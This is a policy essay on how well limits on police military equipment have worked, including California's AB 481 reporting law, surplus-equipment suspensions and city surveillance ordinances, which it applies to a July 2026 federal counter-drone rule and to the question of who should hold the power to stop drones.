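The law's definition of military equipment includes remotely piloted drones and ground vehicles as well as armoured carriers, according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *AB 481*. The Independent Institute's *California Getting First Look at New Law on Police Equipment* says that borrowing or leasing equipment counts as acquiring it. The law also covers equipment that police already owned. In 2022, police in Montclair, a small city east of Los Angeles, had to ask the council for permission to keep using an armoured carrier they had owned since 2002, the Tenth Amendment Center reported.

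Many departments have not complied. Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026), in *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, searched the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments, about one in five, had posted a policy and every annual report since 2022. At least 12 had posted no report on use. Both researchers work for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group that campaigns against militarization. Their search could have missed badly filed documents, though residents would miss them too.

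Posted reports are not always informative. Los Angeles police are among the 16 departments with a full set, yet the Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* found that they failed to track grenades and tear gas effectively or to detail when, why and how they used military equipment. Oceanside's "annual report" was an inventory with no information on use. Dozens of sheriffs have not reported thousands of assault rifles, according to the American Friends Service Committee's *AFSC Report and Call for AB 481 Compliance*. The law exempts standard-issue service weapons, so a sheriff who gives every deputy a rifle can argue that the rifles need not be reported.

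One reason for these failures is that the law has no penalty for a late or missing report. The Sacramento Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of Sacramento Police Department's Military Equipment Use Policy and Inventory Practices* (2025) found no clear way to enforce the law in court, and no California court had yet considered a violation. The only sanction is the council's power to refuse to approve the policy, which a council that does not care whether a report arrives is unlikely to use. LAist's *Santa Ana police have been violating state military equipment law* reports that Santa Ana police admitted at a public meeting of about ten people that they had broken the law for two years. Lindsay-Poland and Tu found a full set of Santa Ana's reports online, which suggests that the department produced the missing ones afterwards.

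Where officials and residents did pay attention, the law changed what police could do. Sacramento's first draft policy let police use a long-range acoustic device, a powerful loudspeaker, to emit a "warning tone" at crowds. A representative of the American Friends Service Committee told a city council committee that police elsewhere had caused lasting pain with such devices. The council committee sent the policy back, and police returned with a version that allowed the device only as a public address system. In San Francisco, the policy that police had to submit in 2022 would have let them use robots to kill in extreme cases. Supervisors approved it, then reversed their vote a week later after protests. Without AB 481, police might have decided this internally.

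The law also exposed poor record-keeping. Sacramento's police department had to correct its published equipment totals, and its leaders then asked the city auditor to examine the inventory. The auditor found that the records were decentralised and that a complete total was hard to establish.

Councils seem to have amended policies more often than they have refused them. Most departments published no comparable figures before 2022, so it is not known whether police now use the equipment less. Better reports would eventually let readers compare one year with the next, but they could not show what would have happened without the law.

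### Other states and city surveillance laws

Several other states limit the surplus military equipment police can get. Since 2015, New Jersey has required the local governing body to vote before police join the 1033 program or take equipment from it. Also in 2015, Montana barred police from taking armed drones, combat aircraft, silencers, grenade launchers and some armoured vehicles from the program, and required public notice of other requests. Virginia passed a similar ban in 2020. No published study appears to have measured whether these laws changed policing.

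Montana's ban applies only to military surplus, as does Virginia's ban on mine-resistant vehicles, so departments in both states can still buy armoured vehicles from manufacturers. Equipment that one place refuses may also go to another. In 2014 the city council in Davis, California, ordered its police to get rid of a mine-resistant vehicle, and police in nearby Woodland took it. The refusal worked for Davis, whose council answers only to its own residents, but the number of such vehicles in the county stayed the same.

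Some cities require elected officials to approve surveillance technology, a rule that suits drone sensors better than a vote on armoured vehicles does. Seattle police bought two drones with a federal homeland security grant, but the mayor cancelled the program in 2013 after protests, and the drones went to the Los Angeles police. That year the city council passed a law requiring approval of surveillance equipment, but in 2014 police bought software for monitoring social media without seeking that approval. A local newspaper revealed the purchase two years later, and in 2017 the council replaced the law with a stricter one that requires a written impact report, public comment and a vote.

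The stricter law covered existing technologies too, and reviewing them took years. The law also depended on officials understanding what they had bought. *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) found cases in which government employees did not recognise that their surveillance systems relied on algorithms or machine learning. A similar problem could arise when a supplier updates a drone sensor to identify faces or vehicles as well.

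Unlike AB 481, Oakland's 2018 law requires a citizens' privacy commission to review each proposal before the council votes, bars the city from signing secrecy agreements with suppliers, and lets residents sue over violations. Oakland's police are among the 16 departments with a full set of AB 481 reports. One city is not enough evidence that the commission caused this, but a body that regularly discusses police technology is more likely to notice a missing report.

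Police can also evade a local ban by asking another agency to do what it forbids. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches that their own cities prohibited. San Francisco voters loosened their city's law the same year, so police there can now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the Board of Supervisors. By then, officers may have come to rely on it.

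### Suspending departments that lose weapons

The Defense Logistics Agency can suspend a department from the 1033 program for losing equipment or breaking the rules. By August 2014 it had suspended 184 state and local departments, according to the news site Fusion, or roughly one in 43 of the about 8,000 agencies then taking part. The share that lost weapons could be lower, because some departments were suspended for breaking other rules, or higher, because inspectors find only some losses.

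Suspension stops the supply of free equipment, but evidence that it changes police behaviour is weak. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, lost its place in the transfer programme after it could not account for 20 of about 200 weapons. The sheriff said this made no difference, because the office could buy weapons with money confiscated from criminals.

Nearby Pinal County shows why a department should not check itself. Its sheriff's office acquired more than $7 million of equipment between 2010 and 2012. The state coordinator responsible for reviewing requests had delegated part of that job to an administrator in the same sheriff's office. The sheriff gave some of the vehicles to non-police organisations and proposed auctioning equipment to balance the budget. The Arizona Republic newspaper exposed this, and federal officials then ordered the office to retrieve what it had given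 away.

The Defense Logistics Agency stopped all weapons transfers nationwide from May 2012 to October 2013. The sponsors of the 2026 bill argue that it resumed them without adequate safeguards. In 2017 the controls were still weak enough for a fake federal agency to obtain equipment. Suspensions and the national freeze probably made departments count their rifles more carefully, but neither dealt with how officers used them.

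### What the effective limits had in common

In the 2015 recall and the policy changes in Sacramento and San Francisco, police needed permission from outside the department to keep or use the equipment. The Pentagon owned the armoured vehicles, and the councils decided whether police could use the loudspeaker and the robots. In practice, AB 481's reporting requirement imposes no such condition, because a department can miss a report and keep using its equipment.

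The rules were also specific. Officials can more easily check whether a department has returned a bayonet or deleted "warning tone" from a policy than whether it has reserved its SWAT team for "high-risk" work. But specific rules cover only the items or uses that somebody thought to list.

Publicity helped the local limits work. Protests led San Francisco to reverse its vote on robots, and reporters uncovered Seattle's software and Pinal County's stockpile. The recall needed much less publicity because federal officials already had the inventory.

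### What police say against these limits

Police object that approval and reporting take staff away from policing. Sacramento has a team that drives its compliance work, and some California departments' reports run to more than 100 pages. A department with ten officers cannot match that, and the state does not reimburse local governments for the work. The burden is a good argument for a short standard form, but not for exempting small departments, which also own armoured vehicles. The ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025) already advises councils on what reports must contain.

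Delay is a more serious objection when a threat changes quickly. A council that meets twice a month cannot approve new equipment in the week before a match. But under AB 481 the council approves the equipment and the policy in advance, so officers don't need a vote before each use. Sacramento's auditor thought the city's schedule was too short and recommended giving the council and public more time to discuss the policy. An emergency exception can cover the rare case that can't wait for a vote, provided the department must later justify using the exception in public.

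Police also argue that criminals can learn what to expect from a list of equipment. That is a strong reason to keep a jammer's frequencies or a team's position secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the kind of information AB 481 requires, such as how many jammers a city owns, what they cost and how often officers used them last year.

Chuck Canterbury, then president of the Fraternal Order of Police, the largest American police union, argued more broadly in 2014 that emergencies needing military equipment could happen anywhere, citing mass shootings in the small towns of Columbine and Killeen. He was right that nobody can predict which town will need an armoured vehicle. But neighbouring departments can share one, and his argument does not justify letting police use it on ordinary days.

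### How the counter-drone rule compares

The July 2026 rule does not require a council, county board or any other elected body to vote on a department's counter-drone policy, though a sheriff who certifies the policy may be an elected official. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* also does not require the department to publish the policy.

A police department that takes a surplus military rifle needs its local governing body to authorize the certificate it files each year, but under the July 2026 rule it needs no such authorization to buy a jammer with a federal grant.

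| Feature of limits that worked | Example | In the July 2026 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody outside the police must agree first | AB 481 votes | Only for some matters, such as permission to transmit |
| Specific items that officials can check | The 2015 recall | Yes, through lists of approved technologies and systems |
| Permission ends unless somebody renews it | AB 481's annual vote | Partly, because the department renews its own certificate |
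| The public can see the policy and the use | Sacramento | Mostly no, because reports go to federal officials |
| Officials can take equipment away | The 2015 recall | No, but they can order police to stop using it |

The federal bodies that keep the approved lists can suspend a product in an emergency, for example if it has a dangerous defect. Police must then stop using it at once, as in a recall, but the department keeps the equipment in storage.

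The rule prevents evasion better than most state and local limits. It applies however a department obtained its equipment, including by purchase or from surplus. A qualified agency may not lend its name to a neighbouring agency while untrained officers do the work. Police may not rely on drone signals that somebody else intercepted without legal authority. A similar provision in San Francisco might have stopped police from getting a neighbouring department to run banned searches.

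State and local approval laws may still apply, but their effect is uncertain. California's list of military equipment includes drones and microwave weapons, so a council would have to approve a remotely piloted interceptor. The list does not mention jammers or radio sensors, although a council can add other equipment. It covers only "remotely piloted" drones, so an interceptor that steers itself arguably falls outside the definition.

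Police who follow the July 2026 rule may act against drones despite state and local laws, so a council may be unable to forbid them to use a jammer they already have. The rule does not clearly extend that protection to purchases, and it states that it does not oblige any small or poorly funded department to acquire equipment. A council therefore has the most control before it approves the money, and much less once the department has the jammer and trained officers.

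Congress is the only elected body that must vote for the powers to continue after 2031, and by then it should have several years of Justice Department reports on how police used them. The federal rule does not entitle local councils to see the reports their own police departments file.

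## Who should hold the capability, and on what conditions?

Under the July 2026 rule, any police department that meets the conditions may stop drones. A government could instead rely on national teams, shared regional units, the armed forces or the owners of the sites at risk. It could also reduce the need for force. Most countries will combine several of these approaches.

### National teams, regional units or every force

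National teams get the most practice, because a federal crew that works at a different event each week encounters more drones than one town's officers do. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House panel in June that the department was considering a joint counter-drone task force because several of its agencies work separately, according to IANS's *US seeks new powers to stop drone threats* (2026).

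The best objection is that there are too few federal crews. Federal officials told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FBI had covered 0.05 percent of the more than 240,000 events eligible for protection, according to the website Legis1. That is about 120 events, and protecting one in a hundred would mean covering 20 times as many.

In a regional unit, many towns share one crew, its equipment and its training, as with some bomb squads. The July 2026 rule allows standing agreements for this, under which officers from neighbouring towns can guard the perimeter, clear the crowd and look for the pilot (text in CustomsMobile, 2026).

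The government's forecast points towards regional units. It expects about 1,500 agencies to qualify for detection within two years but only 150 for mitigation, an average of three per state, so most towns would depend on a neighbouring agency. But because police have about 90 seconds to decide how to respond, a unit an hour away can protect only the places that booked it in advance.

If every force has the capability, so will the officers who are likely to see the drone first. State politicians have pressed hardest for local powers. More than 30 governors wrote to Congress in September 2025, and the SAFER SKIES Act largely resulted from their advocacy, according to Wakefield, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Drones and National Security*. *Burlison Introduces Bill to Expand Counter-Drone Authority* (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, 2026) describes a proposed three-year pilot for up to 4,000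 agencies.

Training is the main obstacle. If the FBI trained 250 officers a year, it would need 16 years to give each of those 4,000 agencies one operator, and that person could not cover every night and weekend. Most operators would also rarely meet a hostile drone, so their skills would fade.

### Soldiers on request

The armed forces have most of the equipment and money. Wakefield and colleagues report that the Pentagon asked for $20.6 billion for counter-drone defence in fiscal 2027, about 40 times FEMA's whole grant program for states and cities. Most of that request depends on separate legislation that Congress may not pass.

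Mullin argues that only "kinetic" means, or physical force, can stop drones on fibre-optic cables, but a police net would also stop them. Soldiers would also arrive late unless a commander had already posted them nearby, and they can misidentify drones, as they did near Fort Hancock. A compromise is to train the National Guard, which governors already command in most emergencies.

### Fewer drones to stop

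Registration and Remote ID help police find a drone's owner, and geofencing software keeps a drone out of restricted areas or warns its pilot. These measures work best on careless pilots, and most of those who strayed into World Cup airspace seem to have been careless.

They could also make alarms more reliable. In the earlier example of 10 hostile drones among 10,000, software that kept nine in ten harmless drones away would cut false alarms from about 100 to 10 and raise the share of real alarms from 8 percent to 47 percent. The figures are invented, but reliability would also improve with similar ones.

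The drone industry has been moving away from software that enforces flight limits. In January 2025, DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, replaced the no-fly zones built into its drones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, arguing that the pilot is responsible. A government that wanted firm limits would have to require them by law, and an attacker could still build a drone without them.

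Civil liberties groups make a similar objection to flight bans. Stanley, Laperruque and colleagues (2026), in *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union, Center for Democracy and Technology*, point out that cities do not generally ban backpacks from public spaces because one might hold a bomb. Barriers avoid the problem because a net on a building does not depend on the pilot obeying a rule.

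### Should owners of power stations be able to stop drones?

Two bills in the U.S. Congress, both called the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), would extend counter-drone powers to private owners. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced one in April, and the House version followed in June. Cotton's bill would let owners of designated high-risk sites, and their staff and contractors, detect and stop drones that pose a credible threat. The designated sites must include nuclear power stations and the electricity grid's most important substations, transformer stations and control centres. Homeland Security would train and certify the operators, who could use only federally listed equipment. The bill authorizes $250 million in grants, and the powers would end in September 2031.

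Cotton told CBS News that hospitals, power plants and water treatment works "can't remain sitting ducks". Owners have guards on site at all hours, while police have other calls to answer. But the bill's minimum list omits hospitals and water plants, so Homeland Security would have to add them.

Several European governments accept the same argument. Rugamer, Marchandon and colleagues (2026) report in *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* that a French law of August 2026 lets approved operators and their contractors jam and shoot down drones near designated sites. Poland has authorised security units working for energy companies to destroy or take over drones in restricted zones. Austria plans similar powers, and Germany is reviewing the question.

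Companies may not act even if they have the legal power to. Two people at energy transmission companies in eastern Europe told Rugamer and colleagues that operators might hesitate until they knew who would pay for injuries or damage. Cotton's bill addresses this by protecting owners from civil and criminal claims except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A passer-by hurt through ordinary carelessness could not successfully sue the company, and the bill does not provide for anyone else to compensate that person.

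The strongest objection is the lack of accountability. Stanley and colleagues note that private companies do not have to answer public records requests. Some companies also have reason to dislike being filmed from above. A guard at a polluting plant, for example, would have to judge whether a drone filming the pollution threatened the guard's own employer. Cotton's bill lets contractors operate the equipment, which the July 2026 rule does not. The bill's new provisions do not repeat the rule's protection for speech, although later regulations could. Like the SAFER SKIES Act, the bill also leaves out the law against jamming.

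Owners could gain a lot from detection alone. Crenshaw and Roberti, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the government to confirm that companies may use radio sensors to find a drone's position and course. They noted that a proposed FAA rule would require sites seeking flight restrictions to be able to receive Remote ID, which malicious pilots are least likely to broadcast. The Justice Department's November opinion settled only part of this question.

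Congress can make a better-informed decision once police have reported how many requests from owners they had to refuse. Nuclear stations have the strongest case for an earlier exception, because federal regulators already oversee their armed guards.

### The options compared

| Option | Speed | Practice | Risk of error | Cost | Spread to other uses | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
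| National teams | Fast only where posted | Frequent | Unfamiliar with local flights | Few crews, much travel | Broad federal powers | Congress and federal auditors |
| Regional units | Fast only where booked | Fairly frequent | Depends on hosts sharing flight plans | Shared | Lower, if busy with events | Split among several towns |
| Every force | Fastest, if an operator is on duty | Rare | Fading skills | Highest | Highest, because crews are idle | Local voters and courts |
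| Armed forces | Slow unless posted | Frequent, but seldom over cities | Powerful weapons | Much equipment already bought | Public may ask for more | Distant from residents |
| Site owners | Fast at the site | Rare at most sites | Guards may mistake critics for threats | Owners and grants | Limited to the site | Weakest |
| Prevention | Works before the drone arrives | Little needed | Blocks some lawful flights | Cheap software, dearer barriers | Bans may multiply | FAA, with public comment |

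Some of these entries are based on evidence that federal coverage has been scarce, that too few local officers have training, and that soldiers made a mistake at the border. The entries on how the capability might spread are inferences from the spread of SWAT teams and phone trackers. The entries on skill depend on the assumption that counter-drone work resembles bomb disposal. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates between different kinds of team.

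### Four places

A regional unit suits stadiums because matches are scheduled in advance and one crew can cover several grounds, which gives it frequent practice. With thousands of people under the drone, the unit would take control of it or catch it in a net, while local officers looked for the pilot. National teams would cover the largest events. The World Cup evidence supports this arrangement only against careless pilots. The stadium's owner should not operate the equipment, because a company would then be deciding whether to bring down an aircraft over its own customers.

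Prisons have the best case for permanent equipment of their own. Drone smuggling there is regular and well documented, so a higher share of alarms will be real and staff will keep their skills through use. Staff can also clear a yard before a drone falls into it. The July 2026 rule offers prison staff a shorter course partly because the perimeter never moves. Nets over yards would reduce the number of drones that staff have to stop. The main risks are that jamming will reach neighbours and that staff will treat a journalist's drone as a smuggler's.

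Barriers and spare parts make more sense than counter-drone crews at all but a few critical substations, because there are too many substations to guard. Leonhard Birnbaum, chief executive of the German energy company E.ON, says it runs about 2,720. Keeping one operator on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, so covering them all would take some 13,600 people. Birnbaum says companies must assume some attacks will succeed. Lithuania is building a fortified substation near the Russian border, and the Baltic states and Poland plan bunkers, nets and stocks of spare parts. Substations are also the easiest targets for autonomous drones, because they don't move and a drone can reach them on a preset route. Jamming the control link would not stop such a drone. No study has tested the barriers against attack, so the case for them rests on the staffing arithmetic and the limits of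 jammers.

A drone at a street protest may be filming the police, which gives them a conflict of interest in deciding whether to stop it. A hostile drone could still threaten the crowd, so leaving a protest without any protection would be hard to defend. A crew from another agency should handle the threat instead, stopping a drone in flight only when it poses an imminent danger to life, and officers should speak to the pilot first whenever they can. Police should not routinely switch on Remote ID receivers, because these would show them where every law-abiding drone photographer was standing. An outside crew would take longer to arrive and might still sympathise with the local police. The case for using one rests on the conflict of interest and on past flight restrictions at Ferguson and Standing Rock, as there is no publicly known misuse of the new local powers at a protest.

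### Conditions on whoever holds it

**Detection should be separate from mitigation.** A department that wants to know what is flying overhead should not have to acquire a jammer too. The July 2026 rule has separate certificates, but it treats a device that can do both as a mitigation system only while mitigation is switched on, so the separation can be a software setting. Buying sensors that cannot jam would be safer, but it would lose time when a real threat appears and another crew must respond. Separation does not limit surveillance, which needs its own rules. The case for separation is mostly argument, based on how other idle tools were put to new uses.

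**Police departments should share a pool of equipment.** Pooling is meant to keep each department from looking for work to justify its own jammer. The history of SWAT teams is evidence that police find new tasks for idle capacity, though no one has studied pooled counter-drone equipment. A pool can run short on a busy Saturday, when six towns may want the same two sets. FEMA's grants also make pooling harder, because nearly all the money normally goes to local agencies.

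**Police should use the capability only for listed purposes.** A list is meant to keep officers from acting against drones that are merely annoying. The July 2026 rule sets broad categories of places and lets a senior official in each department decide whether a place fits one. The evidence supports tighter lists, since specific limits on police equipment have worked better than vague ones. A short list could leave officers unable to act in an emergency that nobody foresaw, so it needs an exception for imminent danger to life.

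**Powers and certificates should have expiry dates.** The American powers end in 2031, and the departments have asked whether officers' certificates should lapse too, for example after 36 or 48 months, according to WaterISAC's *U.S. Federal Government Issues New Rule*. Expiry dates guard against powers that outlive the threat and against fading skills. Researchers have yet to measure whether skills fade in this work, but it is a reasonable assumption. Renewing certificates would take up scarce training places. With 300 certified officers and a 36-month term, about 100 would need renewal each year, or 40 percent of 250 places. A practical test at the officer's own department would free most of those places, and the July 2026 rule already lets qualified departments practise on their own drones.

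Publishing statistics on how often police detect or stop drones, and what harm results, is meant to counter secrecy. Police must already report these figures to the FBI, so publishing totals would take little extra work. The figures might show an attacker where cover is thin, but annual statewide totals would reveal hardly anything. Stanley and colleagues propose aggregate figures as a fallback for flight-restriction reports. California's experience suggests that a duty to publish often fails without a penalty, so a state could withhold the next grant payment until the figures appear.

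**Independent review should be required.** In Pinal County, Arizona, a sheriff's employee helped review the sheriff's own requests, which is evidence that self-checking can fail. An outside reviewer could examine each mitigation afterwards without delaying it. At half a day per case, reviewing the roughly 400 mitigation actions at the World Cup would take one person about 200 working days. Reviewers would need access to secret technical details, and the prospect of review might make officers hesitate. No published study has tested whether review reduces mistakes by counter-drone teams.

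Officials should reclaim counter-drone equipment when a department has no certified operator, has stopped practising or can no longer maintain it. This condition is meant to stop hoarding without rewarding police for jamming more drones, as a simple "use it or lose it" rule would. The 2015 recall of military equipment worked largely because the government still owned it, so new counter-drone grant agreements would have to provide for the equipment's return. A department might still lose a jammer shortly before it needed one.

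**A person should stay in charge of firing.** Human approval is meant to stop a machine from acting on a false alarm. The July 2026 rule requires a certified operator to give the command personally. That is workable for one drone, but an operator with 90 seconds to deal with ten drones has only nine seconds for each decision. Software can track and rank the drones while the operator approves each shot. A government might reasonably let a net launcher fire by itself at a fenced substation with nobody inside, because a mistake would usually damage only a drone, but it should not allow this over a crowd. Human approval doesn't always prevent mistakes, since people approved both of the mistaken laser shots in Texas. It is most useful when the operator has information that the machine lacks, such as a list of authorized flights.
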